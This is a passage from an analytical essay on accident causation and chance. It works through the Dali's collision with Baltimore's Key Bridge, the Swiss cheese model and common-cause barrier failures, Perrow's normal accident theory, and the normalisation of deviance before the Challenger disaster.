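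A rough calculation for 1914 shows that Lebow and Levy disagree about how much $f$, the chance that a crisis escalates into general war, was rising. More detail about the driver's wrong turning cannot settle that. Levy and Mulligan divide the events of 1912–13 into three Balkan crises, which makes seven crises from 1905 to 1914, one of which led to general war. At that rate, Lebow's three years would have brought about two more crises. If each had a one in seven chance of escalating, the chance of war in those years was about 27 per cent, and Lebow is probably right. If German leaders were desperate enough to raise the chance for each crisis to one in two, the chance of war was 75 per cent, and Levy is probably right. A single war in ten years is far too little evidence for estimating $f$, and the period ends in 1914 only because the war began then.

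### The loose wire on the *Dali*

Historians can't rerun 1914, and they have no agreed way to estimate the other routes to war. For some accidents engineers do have one.

At 1.25 a.m. on 26 March 2024 the *Dali*, a 984-foot container ship leaving the port of Baltimore for Sri Lanka, lost electrical power with its bow about 3,200 feet from the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Four minutes and nine seconds later it struck one of the two piers beside the shipping channel. The main spans fell into the river with seven highway workers on them, six of whom died.

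In *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the blackout to one wire among thousands. A printed label sleeve covered too much of the wire's tip, so the wire did not fit fully into its terminal. When the wire lost contact, a circuit breaker opened just as if an operator had switched it off, so no alarm sounded. That cut power to the low-voltage system, including the steering pumps and a pump that supplied cooling water to the main engine. The engine's builders had configured it to stop if the water pressure dropped, and it stopped eight seconds into the blackout.

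An electrician restored power by hand after 58 seconds. The breakers would have done so within 10 seconds if the crew had set them to automatic. Two generators were drawing fuel through a pump meant for flushing the pipes during maintenance, and this pump did not restart on its own after a blackout. The generators ran short of fuel, and about a minute later the ship lost power again. By then it was turning towards the pier. The crew member at the bow could not release the anchor brake at first, and when he did, the ship was 27 seconds from the bridge.

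*Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025), an NTSB press release, traces six deaths to a single loose wire. This causal chain could easily have been broken. The wire controlled a breaker for one of two interchangeable transformers. The crew had not used that transformer for at least seven months until they switched to it the day before the accident, after two blackouts in port. If they had been using the other transformer, the loose wire would not have cut off anything the ship needed.

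The accident depended just as much on timing. If the blackout had come five minutes later, the *Dali* would already have been past the bridge. Investigators later restored the electrical system to that night's configuration and waited. The first blackout came after two days and the next a few days later. If the wire lost contact about once every two days, the chance that it would do so in any particular five minutes was roughly 1 in 600, though the vibration of a moving ship may have raised that chance.

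### The same pier, forty-four years earlier

In 1980 another container ship, the *Blue Nagoya*, lost its steering about 600 yards from the Key Bridge and hit the same pier. The timber and concrete fender around the pier stopped the ship. The impact destroyed the fender and slightly damaged the columns. The fender was rebuilt to its original design.

The two strikes began in much the same way, but the *Blue Nagoya* had about a tenth of the *Dali*'s displacement. The NTSB estimates that the *Dali* hit the pier with over four times the sideways force the pier could bear. Between the two accidents, ships outgrew the bridge's protection, which was essentially unchanged since the bridge opened in 1977. Besides the fenders, the bridge had four dolphins, free-standing concrete-filled cylinders meant to deflect a ship before it reaches a pier. The *Dali* passed them without touching any.

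Ships also hit bridges for reasons other than a loose wire. The NTSB examined Coast Guard records from 2002 to 2023 and found that most bridge strikes by large ships did not involve loss of power, propulsion or steering. In those 22 years, large ships struck 40 of the 176 American bridges over waterways used by ocean-going ships. The *Cosco Busan* hit the protective structure of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge in 2007 partly because medication had impaired its pilot. The *Summit Venture* ran into sudden bad weather in 1980 and brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, killing 35 people.

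### A formula without a trigger

The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) has published a method for estimating how often a ship will bring down a given bridge. It first appeared in 1991, partly in response to the Sunshine Skyway disaster. The expected number of collapses per year is

$$N \times P_A \times P_G \times P_C \times P_F.$$

Here $N$ is the number of ships that pass in a year, and $P_A$ is the probability that a ship goes off course. The geometric factor $P_G$ is the probability that an off-course ship hits a pier, given the shape of the channel and the position of the piers. $P_C$ is the probability that the bridge collapses if a ship hits it, which depends on the ship's size and speed and the strength of the pier. The last factor, $P_F$, accounts for protection and falls towards zero the more that dolphins or artificial islands shield the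 pier. Engineers calculate this for each exposed pier, each size of ship and both directions of traffic, then add up the results.

$P_A$ covers wires, weather and pilots without a separate term for each, and an engineer can estimate it without knowing which will come next. The product of the first three factors is the number of ships a year on course for a pier, which corresponds to $k$ in the simple model. The last two factors correspond to $f$.

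The NTSB carried out the calculation for the Key Bridge after the collapse, using recent traffic:

| Pier | Expected collapses per year |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.000048 |
| 17 | 0.001430 |
| 18 | 0.001442 |
| 19 | 0.000001 |
| All four | 0.002921 |

The *Dali* hit pier 17, but pier 18, on the other side of the channel, was in slightly more danger. The two piers' combined risk was about 1 in 340 per year, almost 30 times AASHTO's threshold of 1 in 10,000 for bridges it classes as critical, including this one.

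If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of at least one collapse over a longer period is:

| Period | At the Key Bridge's computed risk | At AASHTO's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 47 years (the bridge's actual life) | 13% | 0.5% |
| 75 years | 20% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 25% | 1.0% |

The 13 per cent figure is too high for the bridge's actual life, because ships were smaller for most of it. The later rows may be too low if ships keep growing.

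The computed risk is only an estimate. AASHTO describes the force of a ship's impact as extremely complex to determine, and giving the risk to six decimal places overstates its precision. But even if the figure were three times too high, the bridge's risk would still be about ten times the threshold. Hindsight is also less of a worry here than in most accident analysis. The NTSB knew the outcome when it made the calculation, but the method had existed since 1991, and the inputs are traffic, water depth and concrete, which don't depend on what happened to the *Dali*.

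### Would another ship have done it?

Without the loose wire, the Key Bridge would probably not have collapsed, or at least not soon. If the wire had held, the chance of a ship bringing the bridge down was about 0.3 per cent over the following year and about 14 per cent over the following fifty years. The bridge was dangerously exposed by the accepted standard, but it would probably have stood for a century. Even if the loose wire was a fluke, it would be false determinism to conclude that the bridge was doomed anyway.

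There was a case for protecting the bridge even if its collapse was not inevitable. The NTSB puts the cost of a replacement at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. A 1 in 340 chance of losing that sum each year amounts to an average loss of $13 million to $15 million a year, not counting deaths or the closure of the port. The Delaware Memorial Bridge is getting eight large dolphins for about $90 million to $100 million. Similar protection at Baltimore, if it had worked, would have paid for itself in six to eight years on average. The comparison is rough because the new bridge will be better than the old one and, as the NTSB warns, costs at one bridge do not transfer directly to another.

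The outcome also looks less contingent when many bridges are considered together. In March 2025 the NTSB listed 68 bridges, with 30 owners, that large ships regularly pass under and that had no recent assessment. If all 68 had been as exposed as the Key Bridge, the chance of losing at least one in a given year would have been about 18 per cent. If all had been at AASHTO's threshold, it would have been 0.7 per cent. The actual chance is probably between the two, since eight of the first thirteen respondents to finish the calculation reported risks below the threshold.

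The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, never made the calculation, which AASHTO recommended for older bridges but could not require. At a 2006 meeting of the harbour safety committee, a representative of the authority said that the bridge was not designed to withstand a collision with a large ship. The committee's minutes mentioned the subject for years, but no action followed.

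CBS News' *Loose wire on ship may have led to Baltimore Key Bridge collision* reports that the authority still blamed the collapse solely on the *Dali* after the NTSB presented its findings. A court may eventually agree that the ship was solely at fault legally, but the claim is wrong about causes, because the *Dali* could bring down the bridge only if the pier was too weak and the protection too slight to stop it. The NTSB found that the loose wire was the probable cause of the ship hitting the bridge, and that the lack of protection contributed to the collapse and the deaths. E&E News' *Federal probe faults ship's wire failure, lack of bridge reinforcement* reports that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, called the accident preventable. That is true of both the wire failure and the bridge's weakness, so it does not help anyone choose between them.

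### What each account recommends

The NTSB made recommendations about both the ship and the bridge. They differ in how much of the *Dali*'s particular history would have to repeat itself before they were useful:

| Recommendation | Accidents in which it could help |
|---|---|
| Keep label sleeves from blocking wires as workers insert them | Blackouts caused by this fault |
| Inspect electrical connections with infrared cameras | Blackouts caused by poor connections of many kinds |
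| Set breakers to automatic and stop engines shutting down when cooling-water pressure drops | Many blackouts on similar ships, whatever the cause |
| Study backup propulsion and steering for large ships in narrow waters | Most losses of propulsion or steering |
| Calculate each bridge's yearly risk and reduce it if it is over the threshold | Any strike by a large ship, including one in perfect working order |
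| Install systems to stop motorists, and give bridge workers an immediate alarm | Any strike that somebody sees coming |

Someone who knew only the causal chain from the wire to the pier could have written the first three rows. The fifth row comes from asking how else a ship might hit the bridge. The measure in the last row, warning the road crew, might have saved them but would not have prevented the collapse. Police had cleared the bridge of traffic 48 seconds before the impact, but nobody warned the crew, who were on a break in their vehicles. The NTSB thinks the crew may have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed up if someone had told them when the police received their orders, 76 seconds before the impact.

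A narrow recommendation can still be worth making. A warning on the terminal manufacturer's data sheet costs almost nothing, and sound wiring makes a ship safer at every bridge it passes, while a dolphin protects only one bridge. But it would be a mistake to make only narrow recommendations. After the collapse, the Maryland Transportation Authority hired a consultant to calculate the risk for the two parallel spans of its Chesapeake Bay Bridge, and both were above the threshold.

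## Layered safeguards, chance and failures that come together

A trigger usually has to get past several barriers before it does any harm, so $f$, the chance that a trigger ends in disaster, depends on how often all the barriers fail on the same occasion. If each barrier fails rarely and independently, they should almost never all fail together. Much of the argument about accident models since the 1980s concerns why these joint failures still happen.

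### The model of 1997

The best-known picture of failing barriers is James Reason's Swiss cheese model, whose history Larouzée and Le Coze (2020) trace in *Good and bad reasons*. Reason first studied motion sickness and how the senses can mislead the brain. He became interested in everyday slips in the early 1970s, when he spooned cat food into his teapot. He noticed that the mistake was far from random, because he had been doing two similar jobs side by side. One evening in 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a set of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. The planes came from *defence in depth*, the nuclear industry's practice of placing several barriers one behind another. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigators, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese.

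Reason's 1997 book on organisational accidents contains two drawings of the model, and Hopkins reproduces both. In the simpler one, slices with holes stand between a hazard and a loss, and an arrow passes through holes that line up. Some holes are latent conditions, and others are *active errors*, meaning mistakes or rule violations by front-line workers that have an immediate effect.

The fuller drawing adds a triangle below the barriers. Organisational factors such as budgets and schedules shape workplace conditions, which make unsafe acts more likely, and an unsafe act can open a hole in a barrier. Separate arrows from the organisation and the workplace to the barriers bypass unsafe acts. Reason had introduced such a path by 1993, after reading reports on accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, to which the crew's actions did not contribute. He also replaced "latent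 errors" with "latent conditions" on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can weaken a barrier without being a mistake.

The capsize of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987 fits the fuller drawing well. The ship had sailed with its bow doors open. Hudson (2014), in *The Human Factor*, sets out the causes as a tree. The assistant bosun was asleep, the chief officer had left the vehicle deck, and the master assumed that the ship was ready. The bridge had no indicator for the doors, and nobody had set up a system for checking them. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, adds that the crew was too small and overworked, and that managers were pressing it to keep a tight schedule.

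The bow was also low in the water because of an unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities. The tide was predictable, but it coincided with the open doors by chance. The sleeping assistant bosun was an active error, while the missing indicator was a latent condition that did not depend on an error by anyone on board.

### What is random and what is not

Reason thinks it is almost impossible to foresee every local trigger, though people could anticipate some. But he thinks someone with enough access to the system and knowledge of it can look for latent conditions in advance.

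Unsafe acts are also largely unpredictable in their details. Undue time pressure may lead one worker to skip a check, another to misread a label and a third to do something nobody has done before. Reason calls this step from working conditions to unsafe acts "stochastic", meaning it follows probabilities rather than a fixed rule. He therefore sees little point in trying to prevent a repeat of the particular unsafe act behind the last accident. Relieving the time pressure could prevent a class of such acts, including those nobody has thought of.

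He supports this with an analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysts identified 387 root causes, of which at least 92 per cent were man-made but only about 8 per cent began with the operators. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by managers. The percentages depend on where the analysts stopped tracing causes, so the exact share of organisational causes is less certain than the finding that they are common.

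Reason compares latent conditions to pathogens that live in the body until something else triggers disease. He concedes that the comparison would fail if investigators could recognise the pathogens only after an accident. Every organisation has weaknesses, and hindsight makes it easy to pick out the ones that mattered. To be useful, the idea needs indicators that people can measure before an accident and that correlate with higher accident rates across many organisations.

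The model also leaves a large role for timing. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, points out that the holes in real barriers, unlike those in a cheese, do not stay fixed. A reader could easily conclude that the holes in each barrier drift randomly and independently until they happen to line up, which would make a disaster a freak coincidence.

### One in a million, or one in 160

Suppose a harmful sequence has to get past three barriers, each of which fails 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability $0.01^3$, or one in a million.

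Now suppose that the organisation is in a degraded state 5 per cent of the time, short of staff and behind on maintenance, and that each barrier then fails half the time. The rest of the time each still fails 1 per cent of the time. The chance that all three fail is

$$0.95 \times 0.01^3 + 0.05 \times 0.5^3 \approx 0.00625,$$

or about 1 in 160. Someone who knew only the average failure rate of each barrier, 3.45 per cent, and assumed independence would get 1 in 24,000. The true figure is about 150 times higher.

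Even in this example, no barrier's failure causes another's. Within each state the barriers fail independently, like tossed coins. But if the first has failed, the chance that the second fails too is about 37 per cent, compared with 3.45 per cent overall, because the first failure is a sign that the organisation is probably in its degraded state. The degraded state is a common cause, and more than 99.9 per cent of the triple failures occur during it. This changes which precautions are worth paying for:

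| Change | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 160 |
| Make each barrier ten times more reliable in normal times | 1 in 160 |
| Add a fourth barrier that degrades like the others | 1 in 320 |
| Halve the time spent in the degraded state | 1 in 320 |
| Cut each barrier's failure rate in the degraded state from a half to a quarter | 1 in 1,280 |
| Add a fourth barrier that fails 1 per cent of the time in either state | 1 in 16,000 |

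An independent safeguard has to work without the people and budgets that the others depend on. A fixed steel guard over a machine comes close to this, unlike a second inspector from the same overstretched department.

Nuclear risk analysts faced the same problem with backup equipment. A plant may have three pumps so that it can lose two, but the pumps may share a design fault, a maintenance crew or a room that floods. The simplest way to allow for this is the *beta-factor model*. It splits each pump's probability of failure, $Q$, into an independent part, $(1-\beta)Q$, and a part $\beta Q$ due to common causes that disable all the pumps at once. The chance of losing all three is then approximately

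$$\big((1-\beta)Q\big)^3 + \beta Q.$$

If $Q$ is 1 per cent and $\beta$ is 10 per cent, this comes to about 1 in 1,000, whereas simple multiplication would give 1 in a million. Almost all of it comes from the second term, which stays the same no matter how many pumps the plant has.

The invented organisation corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 18 per cent, but the match isn't exact. The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every barrier, so it predicts almost no benefit from a fourth. In the degraded organisation each barrier still works half the time, so a fourth one halves the risk. Analysts also usually apply $\beta$ to groups of similar components, whose failures they can count. A shortage of staff can weaken an alarm, an inspection and a training course at once, and few organisations keep the records needed to estimate the size of this effect.

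Reason (1998) argues in *Achieving a safe culture* that an organisation's culture is uniquely suited to creating and sustaining gaps that line up, because it is pervasive enough to affect all the defences. On this view, gaps that seem to line up by chance often do so because of the culture.

### Are the slices dominoes?

In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, calls Reason's model "a minor variation (mostly graphical)" of Heinrich's dominoes. In her example of a causal chain, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. A screen around the tank would be a barrier. She argues that drawing the screen's failure as a box, a domino or a hole makes no difference, because in every version each event is necessary and sufficient for the next.

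Hopkins replies that Reason's model implies the opposite. If the first barrier fails, Reason expects the second one to hold, and the sequence normally ends there. Each barrier's failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient.

Hopkins is right about this. One push brings down a row of dominoes, but a hazard gets through the Swiss cheese model only if every slice has a hole in its path. Leveson could fairly reply that all the failures together are sufficient for the accident, but that is true of the causes in almost any complete explanation. She also doubts that the model can represent a combination of failures, which engineers call an "AND". Requiring a hole in every slice is an "AND", and Leveson herself remarks that no hole can be skipped.

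Hopkins accepts in a footnote that real barriers, unlike those in Reason's model, are often not fully independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes causes the rest to collapse. He refers readers to his book on the Gulf of Mexico blowout for an example. Dependence can arise when people relax because they trust another safeguard, as when an inspector skims a report expecting an alarm to catch any mistake. Hopkins insists, fairly, that such dependence is not the model's fault, but anyone who calculates a risk from the model has to include it.

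Hopkins also argues that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, not because of extremely improbable events. The three-barrier example supports this, since almost every triple failure happens while the organisation is degraded. Even then, however, the barriers stop seven out of eight sequences, so ordinary luck still determines which day the accident happens and which trigger starts it.

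### The remaining charges

Leveson also argues that the model traces accidents to a single root cause, overemphasises human error, gives too little weight to systemic factors and leaves out weaknesses that go back years. Hopkins rejects all four criticisms, citing the fuller drawing, in which organisational factors lie behind unsafe acts and can damage barriers even when no one acts unsafely. Larouzée and Le Coze also find that Leveson misread the diagram when she described an operator's unsafe act as its final event. In the diagram, the unsafe act is one cause of the final event, the accident.

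These criticisms fail against the 1997 model, but they make more sense as responses to the simplified drawing that Reason published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000, which does not distinguish active errors from latent conditions. Larouzée and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey in which Perneger showed a Swiss cheese diagram without any text to health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Only half understood that the arrow was a path towards an accident, and only 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes. Most saw that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier as a way to do so.

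Leveson makes a stronger objection in a 2011 article that Larouzée and Le Coze quote. She says the model assumes that the barriers are independent and that whether the holes line up is partly random. Larouzée and Le Coze answer several of her other points but not this one. Her objection is true of the simplified drawing, where nothing connects the slices, but it applies less well to the fuller one, where a single organisation lies beneath all the barriers. Reason's remarks on culture contradict it outright. But neither drawing shows how to work out how dependent the barriers are, and without that nobody can tell whether the chance of them all failing together is one in a million or 1 in 160.

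Dekker complains that the model belongs to the Newtonian thinking that Dekker and colleagues criticise in accident analysis generally. According to Hopkins, Dekker takes Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, to imply that every effect needs an equally large cause. Hopkins replies that the law concerns forces. A light pull on a trigger can kill someone without violating Newton's laws.

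Reason's model traces disasters to ordinary decisions about staffing and maintenance, so it does not require large causes either. Reason asks what produced a human error, and the answer may be something as physical as a badly lit dial, even though Dekker also associates the model with treating human error as a final explanation.

This rules out the "Newtonian" label, but part of Dekker's criticism still holds. He objects that the picture is static, and worries that it encourages people to improve each part separately while neglecting the system. In the arithmetic above, an organisation that made every barrier ten times more reliable in normal times would gain almost nothing. In 1995 Reason drew a version with feedback between the levels of the organisation, but he soon abandoned it.

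Larouzée and Le Coze conclude that the debate over whether the Swiss cheese model is linear or systemic should be set aside, because the model's influence on practice matters more. Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the model, and said he had never meant it as a scientific model of that kind. This is a reasonable defence of using the diagram to help engineers and managers talk to each other, but it does not justify declaring a plant safe by counting the slices.

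### Hudson's three theories

The psychologist Patrick Hudson, who worked with Reason on an accident research programme for Shell, goes further and argues that some accidents need a probabilistic theory. Hudson distinguishes three theories of how accidents happen:

| Theory | How causes work | Accidents covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and deterministic | A causes B, and B causes C | 80% |
| Non-linear and deterministic | Causes lie in the organisation and may be out of proportion to their effects | 96% |
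| Non-linear and probabilistic | People and organisations influence the odds of an outcome without fixing it | 99.2% |

Hudson assumes these percentages rather than deriving them from a count of accidents. He labels the 80 per cent a "Pareto assumption", after the rule of thumb that a small share of causes produces most of the effects. He applies it again to whatever is left, so the second theory covers 80 per cent of the remaining 20 and the third covers 80 per cent of the remaining 4. If he had assumed 70 per cent, the second theory would leave 9 per cent of accidents unexplained instead of 4.

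Hudson (2014), in *Accident causation models, management and the law*, uses the same figures slightly differently, to describe how much each way of thinking may have reduced accidents. Neither version justifies saying that 4 per cent of accidents are probabilistic.

Hudson puts the Swiss cheese model in the second row, where it fits awkwardly. He uses "deterministic" to mean partly that something either is a cause or is not, and partly that analysts can reason both forwards and backwards. Reason's model allows backward reasoning, but its triggers and unsafe acts are probabilistic.

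The three theories also work better as descriptions of what people can know than as categories of accident. An investigator looking back at the *Herald of Free Enterprise* can trace a single chain of causes from a sleeping man to open doors to a capsized ship. A year before the ship capsized, a manager at the ferry company could at best have estimated the odds. Hudson comes close to saying this when he notes that even his probabilistic accidents look simple, linear and deterministic in hindsight.

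His "Rule of Three" is more useful in practice. It came out of studies for Shell's aviation business in 1992. A crew scores aspects of a flight such as the weather, the airfield and its own experience. A red score means the flight should not go ahead. An orange score means conditions are marginal, and three oranges count as a red.

Hudson argues that people use spare attention to compensate for each marginal condition. After three, they have little left, and almost any trigger can upset the flight. This loss of attention is then a common cause of failure, because it weakens every barrier that depends on the crew. Hudson gives no accident rates for flights with two or three marginal conditions to support this reasoning, but it does explain how several tolerable conditions can become intolerable together.

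### Normal accidents

Reason and Hopkins look for the organisational weaknesses behind a disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies would produce disasters even if everybody did their job well. *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) summarises this theory, which he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

The theory depends on two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not anticipate. *Tight coupling* means that the system has little slack, so one failure quickly leads to others. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a bad decision. Perrow counts "common-mode connections",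 which are common causes built into the equipment, among the marks of complexity.

At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators responded as they had been trained to, which made things worse. Over half of the core melted. Perrow calls such an event a *system accident* or *normal accident*. By "normal" he means that such accidents are an inescapable part of the system, not that they are common.

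As with ships and bridges, such accidents can be practically inevitable over time even though each one is unpredictable. If each of 400 plants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident every year, the chance of at least one accident among them in a decade is about 98 per cent. Any given plant would still have a 96 per cent chance of avoiding one for forty years.

But the same is true of any constant risk. If the yearly risk at one plant starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth every year, the chance of an accident stays below 10 per cent however long the plant runs. Perrow must therefore also claim that complexity and tight coupling keep the risk from falling far enough. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from the US agency for healthcare research, goes further, describing major accidents in such settings as becoming more probable over time. The cumulative chance grows, but the theory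 gives no reason for the yearly risk to rise.

Perrow is less fatalistic than his reputation suggests. He writes that almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become simpler or more loosely coupled, and that nuclear plants may do so in time. He would abandon, shrink or redesign systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

He also separates accidents from catastrophes. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of the one at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, but the other conditions for a catastrophe were absent each time. A chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when most of the workers and townspeople were elsewhere. Union Carbide, the company behind the Bhopal plant, later had a similar accident at its plant in West Virginia. Less gas escaped, it was somewhat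 less toxic, and hospitals treated about 100 people. Inspectors had declared that plant very safe shortly beforehand, but when they returned afterwards they called it an accident waiting to happen.

### Objections to the theory

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins (1999) argues that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are poorly defined, that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects, that attempts to extend it end up replacing it, and that it has very little relevance to policy.

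Perrow largely concedes that few accidents are system accidents. He excludes Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill because designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes in each of them. Bourrier (2011) also notes that the theory applies to very few accidents and that Perrow applied it narrowly. This limits the theory without refuting it, but it means that four of the most famous disasters of the 1980s are not evidence for it.

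Even Three Mile Island, the founding case of normal accident theory, is open to dispute. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, contrasts Perrow's technological explanation with an alternative account of major accidents. Perrow himself provides some evidence against his explanation. He writes that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but argues that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. The events of 1979 cannot establish this, because it is a claim about all the other ways the plant could have failed.

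The complaint that Perrow's concepts are vague is also hard to dismiss. He places industries on a chart of complexity and coupling, but the chart has no units. After an accident, analysts may be tempted to call a system complex because its parts interacted in a way nobody expected. A fair test would require scoring many systems in advance and then comparing their accident rates. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out a related difficulty, which is that no period without a normal accident, however long, rules out a future one. A single plant's safe record therefore cannot refute the theory, though a comparison across industries could still count against it.

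Hopkins objects to extensions of Perrow's theory that add interest groups and power. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found that group interests often kept people from learning from them. Perrow welcomes this as another reason why accidents are inevitable. Hopkins thinks it is a different theory, and he has a point, because rivalry between departments can ruin safety in a coal mine as well as in a missile base. If group interests explain an accident, the complexity of the technology may not be needed to explain it.

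The charge that the theory is irrelevant to policy seems overstated. Advice to abandon or redesign a technology is policy, even if it is of little use to a manager who has to run an existing plant safely. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* makes the milder complaint that the theory is "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with the difficulties it identifies.

*Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009) summarises Perrow's defence of the theory against other critics that year. He maintained that normal accidents follow from characteristics of the system and are inevitable even if an organisation adopts the practices of highly reliable ones. This restates the disputed claim more than it supports it. Good practices might not remove all the risk, but they could still reduce the frequency of accidents from once in ten years to once in ten thousand.

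Perrow's most useful warning for barrier designers may be that barriers make a system more complex. Perrow cites Sagan's argument that redundant safety devices can do more harm than good, and one of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in such a device. Reason agrees that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who control it. In the example with three barriers, adding a fourth of the same kind improved the odds from 1 in 160 to 1 in 320. If the extra maintenance and paperwork doubled the time the organisation spent in its degraded state, the odds would return to 1 in 160.

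## How organisations come to turn small events into disasters

In the example with three barriers, almost every joint failure happened while the organisation was short of staff and behind on maintenance. The calculation did not explain how an organisation gets into that state. Few organisations choose it, and the people inside may not notice that they have reached it. Barry Turner, Diane Vaughan and Jens Rasmussen each described a way that competent people doing ordinary work can reach it.

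### Warnings that nobody puts together

Turner, a British sociologist, studied public inquiry reports on disasters and published his theory in 1978. According to the summary in *What can we learn from the various non-technical accident causation theories* (Shaba, 2015), a disaster seldom has a single cause, and its causes accumulate, mostly unnoticed, over an *incubation period*. At the start, the members of an organisation share beliefs about which hazards matter. Events then begin to contradict those beliefs. Some people miss these events. Others see them but are busy with something more urgent, or report them to somebody who can't pick them out from everything else. No single event is striking enough to change anyone's mind, so latent conditions build up while confidence stays as high as before. The incubation period ends when a trigger exposes these conditions.

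NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, because hot gas escaped from one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was made of steel segments that met in *field joints*, each sealed by two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA's chief engineer testified that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known the backup was unreliable. The chief of the astronaut office called it "the secret seal". Yet engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had been writing memos about the joint since 1977.

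A long incubation period gives people more chances to step in, as the American sociologist Diane Vaughan points out, so any theory of incubation has to explain why they didn't. Turner's theory explains why the chief engineer, who never heard the warning, didn't act, but it explains much less about the people who examined burnt O-rings after one flight and then approved the next.

### How a burnt O-ring became acceptable

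Vaughan's explanation is the *normalisation of deviance*, which NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as a gradual process in which people redefine something anomalous as normal. It starts when an anomaly breaks a standard but does no serious harm. Engineers study it and conclude that the design can tolerate that much. Their conclusion becomes the standard by which they judge the next anomaly, which may be slightly worse. After enough rounds, the organisation accepts damage that its engineers would have rejected at the outset, and it has a file of analyses to justify doing so.

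Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. The Rogers Commission's account of the following years fits Vaughan's description closely:

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure the joint opened, though it should have closed | Kept the design, later with larger O-rings and thicker shims |
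| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup might not seal once the booster was at 40 per cent of maximum pressure | Waived the rule that required a backup |
| February 1984 | Two joints showed erosion after one flight | Accepted that some erosion would happen |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed a primary ring and heated the secondary ring | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
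| June 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every flight |

The 1984 decision relied on Thiokol's calculation that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Erosion that had broken the design standard could now count as behaviour engineers had predicted, with a margin of 0.005 inches.

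The ring that engineers examined in June 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal, but this one had not. At the commission's hearings, Sally Ride, an astronaut and commission member, pointed out to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect too. Mulloy replied that engineers had traced the fault to a weak leak test, which they had since strengthened.

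But the leak test itself caused damage. Technicians blew air into each joint to check that the rings sealed, and the air made holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. When they raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12 to 56 per cent. At 200 pounds it rose to 88 per cent. Both organisations knew this and kept the higher pressure, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that didn't seal.

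Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's finding that, in the three most controversial cases she examined, including the use of waivers, people had acted "completely in accordance with NASA rules". She had expected to find managers breaking rules. Because they had followed them, stricter enforcement would not have changed what they did.

The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay because of the cold. The joints would be at about 31°F (−1°C), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Managers asked the engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, and one of them, Roger Boisjoly, could only say he had "no data to quantify it".

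In Thiokol's bench tests of 1985, an O-ring at 75°F took 2.4 seconds to regain contact with the metal, and one at 50°F had not done so after ten minutes. The commission's table of flights shows that inspectors had found erosion, soot or signs of heat on field-joint rings after all four launches at 63°F or colder, but after only three of the 19 warmer launches from which NASA recovered the boosters. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. All four came after the increase in leak-test pressure, and counting only the 15 flights since that change, the chance would be about 1 in 90, which is still strong evidence against launching. But this calculation is easy to think of after learning that cold was the problem, and nobody in the meeting had two and a half quiet hours to look for it.

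### Work that moves towards the limit

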